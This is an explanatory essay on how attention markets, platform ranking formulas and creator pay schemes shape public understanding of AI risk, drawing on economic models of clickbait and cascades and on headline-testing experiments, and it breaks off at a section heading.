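# How the competition for attention and the pay of influencers shape public understanding of AI risk

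## How attention is sold, and which AI risks are at issue

The attention economy is the market for people's limited attention. Producers of news, videos and posts compete for it, and platforms gather it and sell it to advertisers. Most people learn about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), and its possible effects on their jobs, from headlines, feeds and videos rather than technical papers. The makers of this content benefit from attracting attention. Many are creators, or influencers, who build a following on social media and earn money or influence from it. Economists, psychologists and media researchers have each studied part of how these incentives affect public beliefs about AI.

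The idea that attention is scarce is older than the platforms. The economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", a line that Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes from his essay on designing organizations. Simon reasoned that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it. Hapgood's *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (2018) points out that this moved the discussion from an excess of information to a shortage of attention. If attention is scarce, somebody has to choose what people will not look at, and that choice is worth money.

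Simon was thinking of organizations, which need filters that pass on only a little of what they take in. A social media feed is also such a filter. X, formerly Twitter, narrows roughly 500 million posts a day to a handful for each user, according to X's *For You Home Timeline Recommendations*. But a manager's filter is meant to save the manager's time, while a feed funded by advertising earns more the longer its users stay.

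### One view, from upload to payout

Suppose a creator uploads a ten-minute YouTube video on whether AI will replace accountants. Whether anyone sees it depends largely on a recommender system, an algorithm that selects which items from a large set to show a user (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022, *How Platform Recommenders Work*). YouTube groups the signals it uses under appeal, engagement and satisfaction. According to its guide to recommendations, it measures appeal partly by how often people click when they see the title and thumbnail, engagement by how long they then watch, and satisfaction by likes, dislikes and survey answers. It combines these with data about each viewer, especially the videos that person has already watched. A video that gets many clicks but that most viewers leave after ten seconds therefore does well on appeal and badly on engagement.

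Suppose a viewer clicks and an advertisement plays. Advertisers commonly buy such slots at a CPM, the price of a thousand impressions. Real prices vary a lot with the subject and the audience, but at an illustrative CPM of $10, one impression brings in one cent. YouTube pays the creator 55% of the net revenue from ads on the video's page, so this view earns the creator about half a cent, and a million like it would earn $5,500. If the viewer stays for six minutes, the view also yields six viewer-minutes, a viewer-minute being one minute of video watched by one person. Neither the creator's earnings nor the viewer-minutes depend on whether the viewer leaves with a true belief about accountants.

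The same creator might cut the video to a 40-second clip for Shorts, YouTube's stream of short vertical videos. Ads on Shorts run between clips, so YouTube pools the revenue from them each month. It uses part of the pool to help cover music licensing and allocates another part to creators according to their share of views. Creators are paid 45% of the amount allocated to them.

YouTube Premium subscribers see no ads. Under terms that take effect on 1 February 2027, YouTube will put 30% of net Premium revenue into a pool, divide the pool according to watch time and views, and apply the same 55% and 45% shares. If subscribers watched only long videos, $3 of every $10 in net subscription revenue would enter the pool, and creators would receive $1.65 of it.

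### How a feed puts posts in order

X has published more of its ranking code than its rivals, so its feed is the easiest to describe exactly. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the version released in 2025. When a user opens the app, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. Machine-learning models predict how the user would respond to each one. Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and a last stage mixes in advertisements.

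The ordering itself comes down to one line of arithmetic, which X gives in the notes to its May 2026 code:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability that this user will take action $i$ (such as liking, replying, reposting, watching or following the author), and $w_i$ is the weight X gives that action. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights. This is engagement-based ranking, which orders a feed by the engagement (clicks, watch time, likes, shares, comments) each item is likely to get.

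The weight given to each action can change which post ranks higher. Bekavac and Mayer cite figures that the researcher Solomon Messing found alongside the 2023 release, in which a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. A careful summary of a study on AI and wages might have a 5% chance of getting a like from a given user and a 0.1% chance of getting a reply. A flat assertion that half of all office jobs will vanish within two years might have a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. If only those two actions count and a like has a weight of 1, the summary scores 0.05 + 0.027 = 0.077 and the assertion scores 0.02 + 0.27 = 0.29. The assertion scores much higher even though fewer people like it, because more people want to argue with it. The formula gives grateful and furious replies the same weight.

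That example should be treated with some caution. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned and AI-assisted reading of a later release, puts the ratio of the reply weight to the like weight at ten to one. The assertion would still score higher at that ratio, by 0.12 to 0.06. A large weight partly compensates for the rarity of an action, so the ratio does not mean that one actual reply is worth ten actual likes, a point the paper makes and popular accounts of the algorithm tend to miss. The public code is also incomplete. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the 2025 system depended on models, lists or settings that X had not released. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the code a company publishes is the code it runs.

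TikTok similarly says it predicts how likely a user is to like, share, comment on, finish or skip a video, then combines these predictions into a score and sorts videos by it. It then replaces videos that are too similar to each other. YouTube departs furthest from ranking by engagement alone. It says its surveys help it "understand satisfaction, not just watch time", and that it recommends videos less often if they could misinform users in harmful ways. An overconfident forecast about AI is probably not nearly harmful enough to meet that standard on any platform.

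### What creators earn, and on what terms

Platforms pay creators two kinds of income by formula, shares of advertising revenue and money from bonus funds. A bonus fund is money that a platform sets aside for creators and distributes by its own rules, without tying payments to particular advertisements.

| | Basis of pay | Published rate | Threshold for joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, long videos | Ads on the video's page | 55% of net revenue | 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 watch hours in a year; under the 2027 terms, 8,000 hours for new applicants |
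| YouTube Shorts | Share of views in a monthly pool | 45% of the creator's portion | 1,000 subscribers and 10 million views in 90 days; under the 2027 terms, 20 million for new applicants |
| TikTok | Videos over one minute, by a formula | None | 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in 30 days |
| X | Impressions on paying subscribers | None | 500,000 impressions on verified users in 90 days, 500 verified followers and a paid subscription |

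The existing YouTube thresholds come from SubSub's *The State of YouTube 2026*, a vendor's guide; the other YouTube figures come from YouTube itself. YouTube is also raising the requirements for channels already in the programme. From February 2027, a channel will share in Shorts revenue only while it has 10 million qualified views over the previous 90 days, or about 111,000 a day. Most people who make short clips about AI as a sideline will earn nothing from the ads around them.

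TikTok's *Introducing the New Creator Rewards Program* (2024) lists originality, play duration, audience engagement and "search value" as the factors in the program's formula. Search value rises when a video matches what people are already searching for, so creators have a direct reason to cover whatever AI story is worrying people that week. Buffer's *What You Need to Know About the TikTok Creator Rewards Program* lists the same entry thresholds. TikTok privately shows creators their earnings per thousand views but publishes no general rate.

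X changed how it pays creators in September 2026. Mercante (2026) writes in *X creates a new revenue model for creators* that the earlier scheme paid any subscriber with enough reach, including people who copied others' work or set out to enrage readers. Under the new *Original Content Rewards Program*, an impression counts only if a paying subscriber sees at least half of the post in the home feed, and each subscriber counts only once. Copied material, misleading content and posts with a helpful Community Note, a correction that users write and rate, earn nothing. X counts reactions to the news as original work, so creators can still earn money by commenting on other people's claims about AI. X pays every two weeks, with a minimum payout of $30. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X Money will be the only payout option for U.S. creators* that American creators must take their payouts through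 X's payment service, X Money.

A platform can reward creators with reach as well as money. The economic model in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) implies that a platform may do best by using both, and by paying cash only to its most able creators.

Creators also earn income outside the formula. A sponsor pays a fixed fee for a mention or a whole video, often regardless of ad revenue. Audiences pay directly through memberships and tips, and YouTube passes on 70% of that money. Foundations and companies give grants for a body of work. A creator may also earn a fee each time a viewer follows a link, or a commission when the viewer buys something. An ad share pays the same for a frightened viewer as for a reassured one, provided both keep watching. But a sponsor or funder may care very much what the video says, so disclosure (telling the audience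 who paid for a post) becomes an issue once organizations with a stake in AI pay for messages about it.

### What people claim about AI

The claims about AI risk that compete for attention fall roughly into three groups. The group with the highest stakes concerns existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks such fears are greatly exaggerated. The disagreement is largely about whether systems much more capable than people would pursue aims that conflict with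 ours, and whether people would notice in time to correct them. Researchers have not settled either question. When AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed more than 2,700 AI researchers in 2023, the median respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Many put it far lower or far higher.

Claims about immediate harms concern problems that AI already causes or is about to cause, such as bias, fraud and misinformation. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Researchers rarely deny that these harms exist, but they disagree about how large they are and whether talk of extinction draws attention away from them, as Gebru and the linguist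 Emily Bender say it does.

The remaining family is about economic change: jobs, wages, productivity and growth. Nearly every economist expects AI to have some effect, but they disagree about how much and how fast. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. A year earlier, the economist Daron Acemoglu had estimated that AI would add less than 1% to productivity over a decade. Job loss belongs to two families, because a layoff that has happened is an immediate harm, while a forecast of mass unemployment is a claim about economic change. They need quite different evidence.

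Some people are optimistic about each of the three families of risk. Videos that promise cures and abundance, or that call AI a bubble, compete for the same viewing time as videos that predict catastrophe.

### Framing, salience and hype

Framing means choosing which aspects of a subject to stress, and so what kind of problem it appears to be. If a firm installs a chatbot and cuts 500 call-centre jobs, a creator can present this as a story about workers' livelihoods, cheaper service, or machines slipping out of human control. Each version may use the same facts but suggest a different remedy. YouTube coaches creators in framing. For example, it suggests retitling a video called "In-depth analysis of economics in the coffee market" as "Why Is Your Coffee So Expensive?" Retitling a video this way isn't dishonest, but under the same advice, the natural title for a study of which clerical tasks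 software can perform is "Will AI Take Your Job?", a question the study may not answer.

Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think are important, which is separate from what they believe about it. Someone may tell a pollster that AI could well end in disaster, yet name the cost of housing as the country's most important problem. A month of alarming videos could move AI up that person's list without changing their belief about it.

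Hype is exaggeration of a technology's promise or peril beyond what the evidence at the time supports, though scholars' definitions differ. In a well-known case from 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would plainly outperform them within five years. His remark was a promise to hospital managers and a threat to medical students. The evidence then covered only narrow tasks in reading images, far short of a radiologist's whole job. That gap makes the remark hype, more than the fact that hospitals were still training radiologists a decade later, because a forecast's outcome doesn't show whether the evidence supported it when it was made.

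### Made, seen and believed

What gets made, what gets seen and what people come to believe each need separate evidence. Suppose a researcher counts every video about AI posted in a month and finds that three quarters are alarming. That count measures supply, which creators' pay may help to explain. If feeds mostly recommend the remaining quarter, the typical viewer sees a reassuring video, but only data on views or viewer-minutes would reveal this. Those viewers' beliefs may not change, either because they distrust what they watch or because they have already made up their minds. To find out, researchers have to survey them, preferably before and after they watch, and compare their answers with those of similar people who saw something else.

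## Economic models of what creators make when attention pays

Suppose a creator has finished a video about AI and accountants and must choose between a sober title and an alarming one. In this invented example, 40 of every 1,000 people who see the sober title click on it and watch for six minutes on average, which makes 240 viewer-minutes. The alarming title gets 100 clicks per 1,000, but some of those viewers expected more drama and leave early, so the average falls to four minutes and the total is 400 viewer-minutes. A feed that ranks by expected watch time will therefore place the video higher with the alarming title, and would do so as long as viewers watched for more than 2.4 minutes on average.

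The alarming title also earns the creator more. At 0.55 cents a view, the payout in the earlier YouTube example, 1,000 impressions earn 22 cents with the sober title and 55 cents with the alarming one. The feed will probably then show the alarming version to more people, which widens the gap in earnings.

This arithmetic covers one creator and one video. Economists usually study what happens when every creator knows how the feed ranks items and expects rivals to know it too.

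### Quality and gaming tricks

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model competition for engagement as a game between two or more creators. Each creator makes one item and chooses how much to invest in quality, such as fact-checking, and in gaming tricks, such as sensational wording or a flashy thumbnail. Both increase engagement, but gaming does so at a lower cost and makes the item worse for the user, while quality makes it better. The platform recommends the item with the highest engagement among those the user would be willing to consume, and that item's creator receives a payoff of 1. All creators bear the costs of their investments, whether or not the platform recommends their items.

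In the simplest version, with $q$ for quality and $g$ for gaming,

$$\text{engagement} = q + g, \qquad \text{user's benefit} = q - \frac{g}{t} + \alpha, \qquad \text{creator's cost} = q + \gamma g$$

Here $t$ is the user's tolerance for gaming tricks, $\alpha$ is the user's benefit from an item made with no effort, and $\gamma$ (at least 0 and less than 1) is the cost of gaming relative to quality. Users leave if their benefit would be negative.

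In an example where $t = 1$, $\alpha = 1$ and gaming takes no effort ($\gamma = 0$), an item with no quality and no gaming gives the user a benefit of 1 and produces no engagement. Adding one unit of gaming raises engagement to 1 but cuts the user's benefit to zero, the least that the user will accept. The creator must then add quality to offset any further gaming. A quality of 0.5 allows gaming of 1.5, for an engagement of 2. No creator will invest more than 1 in quality, because winning is worth only 1.

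In a Nash equilibrium, no creator can do better by changing only their own strategy. If a creator always made the same item, a rival could beat it with slightly more effort, so at equilibrium the creators choose at random. With two creators in this example, each is equally likely to choose any quality between 0 and 1. The winning item is fairly good, with an average quality of two thirds, but every item also contains just enough gaming to cancel out its value, so the user's benefit is always zero.

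Now suppose the platform recommends acceptable items at random. Effort no longer improves a creator's chance of being recommended, so both creators make the item that takes no effort, and the user gets a benefit of 1. In this case the user is better off with plain, mediocre items than with well-researched ones full of tricks.

Immorlica and colleagues prove that this holds more generally. If all users have the same tolerance for gaming and $\alpha$ is above zero, engagement-based ranking leaves them strictly worse off than random recommendation. If $\alpha$ is zero or negative, users gain nothing from either method. When users differ, either method can do better. Immorlica and colleagues show this with examples from a version of the model based on watch time, with two types of user. The examples where engagement-based ranking does better require the two types to be fairly similar, while those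 where random recommendation does better require them to be far apart.

The model therefore supports random recommendation only if items made with no effort have some value. That seems plausible for a cat video, but an explanation of AI risk by someone who has done no research may have zero or negative value.

In the model, quality and gaming also rise together, so the best-researched item has the most tricks. If that is right, an alarming title is poor evidence that a video is bad. The authors looked for the same pattern in a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users rated posts from their own feeds. They used a post's anger as a measure of gaming and its number of likes as a measure of quality. The correlation was positive but weak, about 0.13 in the engagement-based feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Likes are a questionable measure of quality, because the data would look much the same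 if anger simply made posts more popular.

In the model, the quality of what people consume can fall when tricks take more effort to use, because creators still need the tricks to compete and have less effort left for quality. The paper concludes that publishing a ranking formula, as X has done, might improve quality, because creators would waste less effort working out how to exploit it. The proof covers only users who all have the same tolerance. With enough variety among users, ranking for engagement can even produce less engagement than ranking for quality would, if the platform could observe quality.

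We can't tell from the model whether an alarming title is a gaming trick, because bad news can be more useful to readers than good news. *You get what you want* (McCluskey, Swinnen and Vandemoortele, 2015) starts from the fact that losing a given sum hurts most people more than gaining it helps them. An accountant who might lose $20,000 a year to automation therefore has more to gain from knowing in advance than one who might earn $20,000 more. Readers will want more reports of bad news as a result, and news outlets can supply them without deceiving anybody. A feed full of warnings about jobs could reflect this demand, exaggeration, or both.

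### What changes when rivals and audiences adapt

Immorlica and colleagues assume that users can judge an item's quality perfectly before they consume it, and they acknowledge that this is a simplification. The simplification matters a great deal for content about AI, because few viewers can tell a careful forecast from a careless one.

Chujyo, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity*, drop this assumption. Viewers in their model can either make an effort to find good items or watch whatever comes along. Creators earn the same amount per view for good and bad work, and both groups gradually move towards whatever pays better. High quality can survive only if

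$$m\sigma(1-\sigma)(b_H - b_L) > c_A$$

where $m$ is the number of items on offer, $\sigma$ is the share of them that a viewer has time for, $b_H - b_L$ is how much more a viewer gains from a good item than from a bad one, and $c_A$ is the cost of being selective.

In one of the paper's numerical examples, there are 20 items, viewers have time for half of them, a good item is worth one unit more than a bad one, and being selective costs 10. The left side is 5, so viewers stop looking for quality and creators stop providing it. In another example, the gap in value is 3 and the cost is 2, so the left side is 15 and high-quality work can continue. With that example's pay and production costs, about 93% of creators do high-quality work, although only about 4% of viewers are selective. A few selective viewers are enough to make good work worthwhile because it is cheap to produce relative to pay.

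The inequality does not include creators' pay, so if viewers find it too hard to identify good work, paying more per view won't bring it back. Making work easier to check, for example through labels or better search, might. Checking a claim about what AI will do to wages can take a specialist days, so $c_A$ is probably high for this subject.

Creators also respond to the platform's estimate of what users like, which may be wrong. In the model in *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (2025), the platform estimates each user's tastes from noisy data, and a creator never loses by moving closer to the estimate. If a platform mistook anxious clicking for interest, creators would learn to make people anxious. A platform may even promote poor content on purpose. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* shows that recommending items that are not worth the viewer's time can be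 profitable, because exposure encourages their creators to work harder. Its model also produces what the paper calls an attention cliff, where creators below a certain level of ability get no views and those just above it get a substantial number.

Some creators care about what the audience ends up believing. *The Battling Influencers Game* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) models influencers who each want to move an audience to a particular point on a scale. The audience simply combines the messages it hears. For example, two influencers might rate the danger of AI from 0 to 6, with the audience believing the average of what they say. One thinks the right answer is 2 and the other thinks it is 4. If both are honest, the audience settles on 3. But the first can pull the audience closer to 2 by saying 1, the second can respond by saying 5, and they continue until one says 0 and the other says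 6. The audience still ends up at 3, but it has heard only extreme views.

The result is odder when both influencers are on the same side of the midpoint. Suppose one thinks the right answer is 1 and the other thinks it is 2. The first says 0, the lowest possible answer. The second then says 4, which brings the average to exactly 2. The second influencer thinks AI is less dangerous than the midpoint of the scale but has presented it as more dangerous. Wu and colleagues prove that when influencers all have different goals, at most one stops short of an extreme at equilibrium, and that one gets the audience to believe exactly what they want.

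Real audiences do not average messages so mechanically, and many people ignore a speaker who always gives the most extreme answer. But speakers have an incentive to compensate for resistance in other models too. In *Network-Induced Strategic Communication in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), speakers overstate more when their listeners hear many competing sources or are slow to change their minds. Both conditions are common in public arguments about AI.

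Generative AI changes the costs of production. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) studies a platform whose creators can all use the same AI model. At equilibrium, none of them strictly prefers to work by hand. No payment scheme of the type in the paper can preserve the existing mix of content unless the AI model reproduces that mix perfectly. If the model produces content about robot uprisings more readily than content about payroll software, the platform will end up with too much content about robot uprisings.

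### How a crowd settles on the wrong answer

The models above largely leave out how viewers influence one another. A person who sees that thousands of others have shared a post may reasonably take that as evidence that it is true. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) how this inference can mislead people even when everyone is rational.

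Suppose people take turns answering a yes-or-no question in public, such as whether AI will reduce the number of accountants within five years. Each person has private evidence that points to the right answer 60% of the time, and can see the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them. If the earlier answers and their private evidence balance out, they follow their private evidence.

The first person, Ann, follows her own evidence. Bob can work out what she saw from her answer. If his evidence agrees with hers, he gives the same answer. If it disagrees, the two cancel out, and he follows his own. If Ann and Bob both said yes, Carol, who comes third, should say yes even if her own evidence favors no, because she has two pieces of evidence against one. Nobody can then infer her evidence from her answer, so everyone after her is in the same position. This is an informational cascade, in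 which people rationally ignore their own evidence and follow those who went before.

The crowd locks onto the wrong answer if Ann and Bob are both misled, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. It locks onto the right one if both have good evidence, with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If they disagree, Carol is back where Ann started and the process begins again. The probability that the crowd eventually settles on the wrong answer is therefore

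$$\frac{0.16}{0.16 + 0.36} = \frac{0.16}{0.52} \approx 31\%$$

No matter how many people join in, that is only a little better than the 40% chance of error each person would have alone. If 101 such people pooled their evidence and took a majority vote, they would be wrong only about 2% of the time, but nearly all of their evidence stays private.

In the original paper, undecided people toss a coin, and the chance of a wrong cascade rises to about 37%. Bob may then agree with Ann by luck, and Carol can't tell whether his agreement is real. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) points out that a little overconfidence can therefore help everyone else. If Bob sticks to his own evidence, Carol learns something from his answer.

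A leader who is slightly better informed than everyone else can make the crowd wrong more often. Suppose Ann goes first, her evidence is right 61% of the time, and everyone knows it. Bob should then copy her even when his own evidence disagrees, and so should everyone after him. The crowd's answer therefore depends only on Ann's evidence and is wrong 39% of the time, compared with 31% when she is no better informed than the rest. A famous AI researcher who posts first could have this effect, although a leader who was right 90% of the time would improve the crowd's answer.

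Cascades are also fragile, because people know that even the agreement of a million rests on the evidence of the first few. One new piece of public evidence against the majority view, no better than what one person has privately, can be enough to make people rely on their own evidence again. So opinion may reverse quickly after a long period of agreement, even if the facts have changed little.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that early choices matter. Bikhchandani and colleagues report that when researchers ran several separate music markets in which people could see what others had downloaded, a song's popularity in one market was only weakly related to its popularity in the others.

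Unlike in the model, posts on social media often contain reasons, which let later readers learn more than they would from a bare yes or no. Cascades also depend on people having only a few possible actions. Liking or sharing is a yes-or-no choice, so it hides how sure somebody is. If people instead posted their own probability that AI would cut accounting jobs, a small difference in evidence would usually change the answer slightly, and others could keep learning from the answers. But a feed that gives more reach to posts with early engagement makes the first few reactions even more important than in the model.

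### When repetition makes a claim plausible

Informational cascades can arise solely from careful reasoning about other people's choices. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, add psychology and social pressure. They begin with the availability heuristic, by which people judge how likely something is from how easily examples come to mind. After a week of videos about people who lost their jobs to AI, a viewer can easily recall several cases and may conclude that such losses are common, even if every video was about the same ten people.

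In an availability cascade, a claim seems more plausible the more often people repeat it, which leads still more people to repeat it. The process is partly informational, because people learn from what others appear to believe, and partly reputational, because people say what they think will win approval or stay silent to avoid disapproval. A researcher may hide doubts that AI could cause extinction from colleagues who fear it, or hide that fear from colleagues who would laugh at it. In both cases, public discussion shows more agreement than there is, and newcomers treat that agreement as evidence.

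Kuran and Sunstein use the term availability entrepreneurs for people who try to start such cascades to advance a cause. In their examples, businesses publicized unusually large damages awards to build support for limiting lawsuits, and environmental groups drew attention to the toxic waste at Love Canal and the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island to argue for tighter regulation. Kuran and Sunstein stress that these campaigns can do good by getting people to discuss a long-neglected problem. The campaigns can also do harm by causing many people to misjudge the size of a risk.

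The mechanism works equally well for true and false warnings. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, makes this point about a resignation post that spread widely in September 2026, and concludes that its reach is not evidence that it was more credible than earlier warnings. Its reach is not evidence that the warning was wrong, either. A cascade explains why many people came to believe a claim at once, but finding out whether the claim is true still requires looking at the original evidence.

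Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What?*, argues that cascades help to explain why groups and nations fear different risks, since each has its own vivid examples. He adds that precautions also create hazards, and that people may overlook these if they are harder to picture. For instance, people may overlook the harm from delaying a useful medical system because the delay produces no memorable footage.

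Reassurance can spread in the same way, though there are usually fewer dramatic events to support it. A famous failed forecast is one of the most effective examples to cite. People who easily recall Hinton's remark about radiologists may be too quick to dismiss the next prediction about jobs, whatever the evidence for it.

### Honesty, reputation and the rewards for calm

In most of these models, creators care only about winning attention or influencing an audience. Many real creators also want to be right, and would give up 160 viewer-minutes per 1,000 impressions to avoid a misleading title. This changes what those creators make, but it may not change much of what people see. Even if nine in ten creators refuse to exaggerate, a feed that ranks by watch time can still fill its top places with work from the rest. The honest majority helps viewers only if viewers look for its work or the platform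 rewards it.

Reputation gives even a selfish creator a reason for restraint. In the example of the two titles, the alarming channel might lose 5% of its audience after each video because people feel misled. Its first video brings in 400 viewer-minutes for every 240 from a sober one. Its eleventh brings in slightly fewer than a sober video, and by the twenty-fourth the sober channel has more viewer-minutes in total. If the loss is only 1% per video, alarming videos bring in more than sober ones until about the fiftieth. These figures, like the original ones, are invented, but they show that the outcome depends on how quickly exaggeration drives viewers away and how long the creator plans to stay in business.

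Several models do include this kind of punishment. *How Media Competition Fuels the Spread of Misinformation* (2024) assumes that false stories win attention in the short term but gradually destroy a source's credibility. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) treats trust as a public score that speakers must manage over time, since what they report raises or lowers it. *Modeling Misinformation as a Commons Problem* (2026) assumes a common stock of trust that falls as people give more attention to misinformation. If creators share trust in this way, one who exaggerates gets all the extra views but bears only part of the damage, and careful creators bear the rest.

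Audiences also have to discover that a claim was false before they can punish the creator for it. Viewers can check within a day whether a company has laid off 500 people, but they must wait until 2035 to check a forecast about unemployment that year, and the channel may no longer exist by then. The problem is worse for existential risk. If a reassurance proved false, there might be no one able to complain, and a decade without catastrophe would not show that an earlier warning had been unreasonable. Reputation should therefore restrain claims about present harms more than claims about the distant future.

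In most of the models, creators also earn money according to how many views they get. But *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* cites a projection that sponsored content will provide 59% of American creators' social media revenue in 2026, compared with 24.4% from platform payouts. Sponsors may prefer a calm and trusted presenter to one who gets more clicks.

The winning title in the title example doesn't have to be the frightening one, either. If "Why AI Won't Take Your Job" got the 100 clicks, the feed would favour that. Experiments can test whether negative wording attracts more clicks, but theory suggests the answer will depend on the audience. *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (Kanik and Hakobyan, 2026) studies people who like posts that match their own opinions and who want likes themselves. Suppose 45% of an audience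 is very worried about AI, 45% thinks the worry is absurd, and 10% is neutral. A neutral person can get many more likes by joining one of the camps. If 80% were neutral, people with strong views would gain by sounding moderate.

In the divided case, neutral posts can disappear, and neutral people may end up worse off than if they had all said what they thought. Kanik and Hakobyan find that feeds that show people what they already agree with reduce this effect, because a neutral post can then reach a neutral audience. Opinions in their model never change, so a feed could fill with extreme posts about AI without changing what anyone believes.

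## Experiments on headlines, feeds and short videos

Researchers can test whether bad news gets more clicks by showing different people different headlines for the same story. Upworthy, an American website that built a huge audience through social media in the early 2010s, routinely tested headlines this way. Its editors commonly drafted 25 headlines for a story and showed each of the most promising few to a random share of visitors. Upworthy later gave its records to researchers. These tests, like nearly all the experiments on feeds and short videos, were not about AI, so they are a guide to content about AI only as far as it resembles the content tested.

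### What one negative word is worth

In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analyzed 12,448 of Upworthy's tests, with 53,699 headlines and 2.8 million clicks. They used a standard word list to count negative words, such as "wrong" and "awful", and positive ones, such as "love" and "beautiful". Because they compared headlines for the same story, the results reflect wording rather than subject matter.

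In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click-through rate (the share of people shown a headline who click on it) by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average click-through rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word would raise it to about 1.42%. Over a million impressions, that would bring 320 extra clicks and earn a creator $1.76 at the 0.55 cents a view used earlier. By contrast, the invented title about accountants got two and a half times the clicks of the sober title it was compared with.

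Whole headlines did differ a lot in how often people clicked on them, though. Upworthy tested four for a story about cannabis, and the click-through rate ranged from 0.58% for the worst to 0.94% for the best.

Robertson and colleagues found that fear words slightly reduced clicks, anger words had no clear effect, and sadness words slightly increased them. They had expected fear and anger to attract clicks, and they suggest that these emotions may matter more when people decide what to share, because sharing is public and clicking is private. If so, a frightening title about AI could spread widely among people who comment on it without getting many extra clicks from everyone else. Negative wording had its strongest effect on stories about government and the economy, which are probably the closest match to warnings about AI and jobs.

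Counting negative words also doesn't measure how strong they are. One AI channel changed "blackmail" to "murder" in a video's title, which may have left the number of negative words unchanged.

### Checks on the Upworthy result

In some of the Upworthy tests, one headline was shown to many more people than another, which shouldn't happen if a computer assigns visitors at random. Matias (2024), who helped to publish the archive, thinks the likely cause was a cache, which stores ready-made copies of web pages. Every visitor would have seen the same headline until the stored copy expired, and then the next one. Morning readers may differ from evening readers, so those comparisons were no longer fair. Matias, Munger and colleagues report in *Correction to: The Upworthy Research Archive* that the fault may affect 7,004 tests, or 22% of the total. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis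 without the suspect tests and got almost identical results.

Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, also reproduced the original figures, then had two large language models rate the tone of each headline, which word counts can easily get wrong. With these ratings, negative headlines still got more clicks, but positive ones no longer got fewer. The evidence that positive wording puts people off is therefore much weaker than the evidence that negative wording attracts them.

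Other researchers have found similar effects, but often in the same archive. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) studied 43,932 Upworthy headlines and found that negative words and words about group identity each add to a headline's appeal. This helps explain what Upworthy's readers clicked on, but it doesn't show whether readers elsewhere behave the same way.

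*Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* draws on more than 150,000 randomized headline tests from 398 news platforms and finds no average effect of negative wording. Negative wording helped headlines on some platforms and hurt them on others, and neither the content nor the structure of the platforms explained the difference. In five further experiments with 8,369 people, the effect depended on what readers wanted. Those looking for credible information tended to see negative language as an attempt to manipulate them and were less inclined to engage, while those looking for enjoyment sometimes found it more appealing.

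That fits Upworthy, since few people visited the site for sober reporting. It also means there may be no general answer to whether alarm about AI attracts an audience. An accountant deciding whether to retrain may distrust a title that they would click on while browsing late at night.

*Anticipating Attention* (Hagar, Diakopoulos and DeWilde, 2021) gives another reason not to overstate the effect of any one kind of wording. It covers 140,918 headline tests with clear winners from 293 web domains. Negative headlines did slightly better, but the correlation between tone and clicks was only 0.028, so tone accounted for less than 0.1% of the variation in how headlines ranked. When publishers tested the same two headlines more than once, the winner changed 26% of the time.

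### How a small advantage can change what creators make

Even a small advantage can matter if creators keep testing titles and copying the winners. Suppose creators draft ten titles for each video, and five contain an extra negative word that raises clicks by 2.3%. The titles also differ in other ways that typically move clicks up or down by about 20%, roughly the spread in the Upworthy examples. If clicks follow a bell curve, the winning title contains the extra word about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the word made no difference. That gap is too small for a creator to notice in a few results.

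Suppose creators then base their next titles on the winners, so that 55% of the next batch contain the extra word. If the word has the same advantage in every later batch, nearly 90% of winning titles contain it after ten rounds. This can happen even if no creator believes that negativity works or wants a gloomier channel.

Creators have good reason to run such tests. Hagar and colleagues found that the median winning headline had a click-through rate 23% above the average for its test, a far bigger gain than a creator could expect from following a rule about negative words.

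Still, real creators are unlikely to follow this pattern so neatly, because they copy imperfectly and tests often pick the wrong winner. The advantage may also fade. Upworthy's headlines got fewer clicks over the years, and Robertson and colleagues think this may be because its style was no longer new. Repeated testing also exaggerates whatever a particular audience slightly prefers, so if a channel's audience distrusts negative wording, the same process will fill the channel with calm titles.

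### What ranking amplifies

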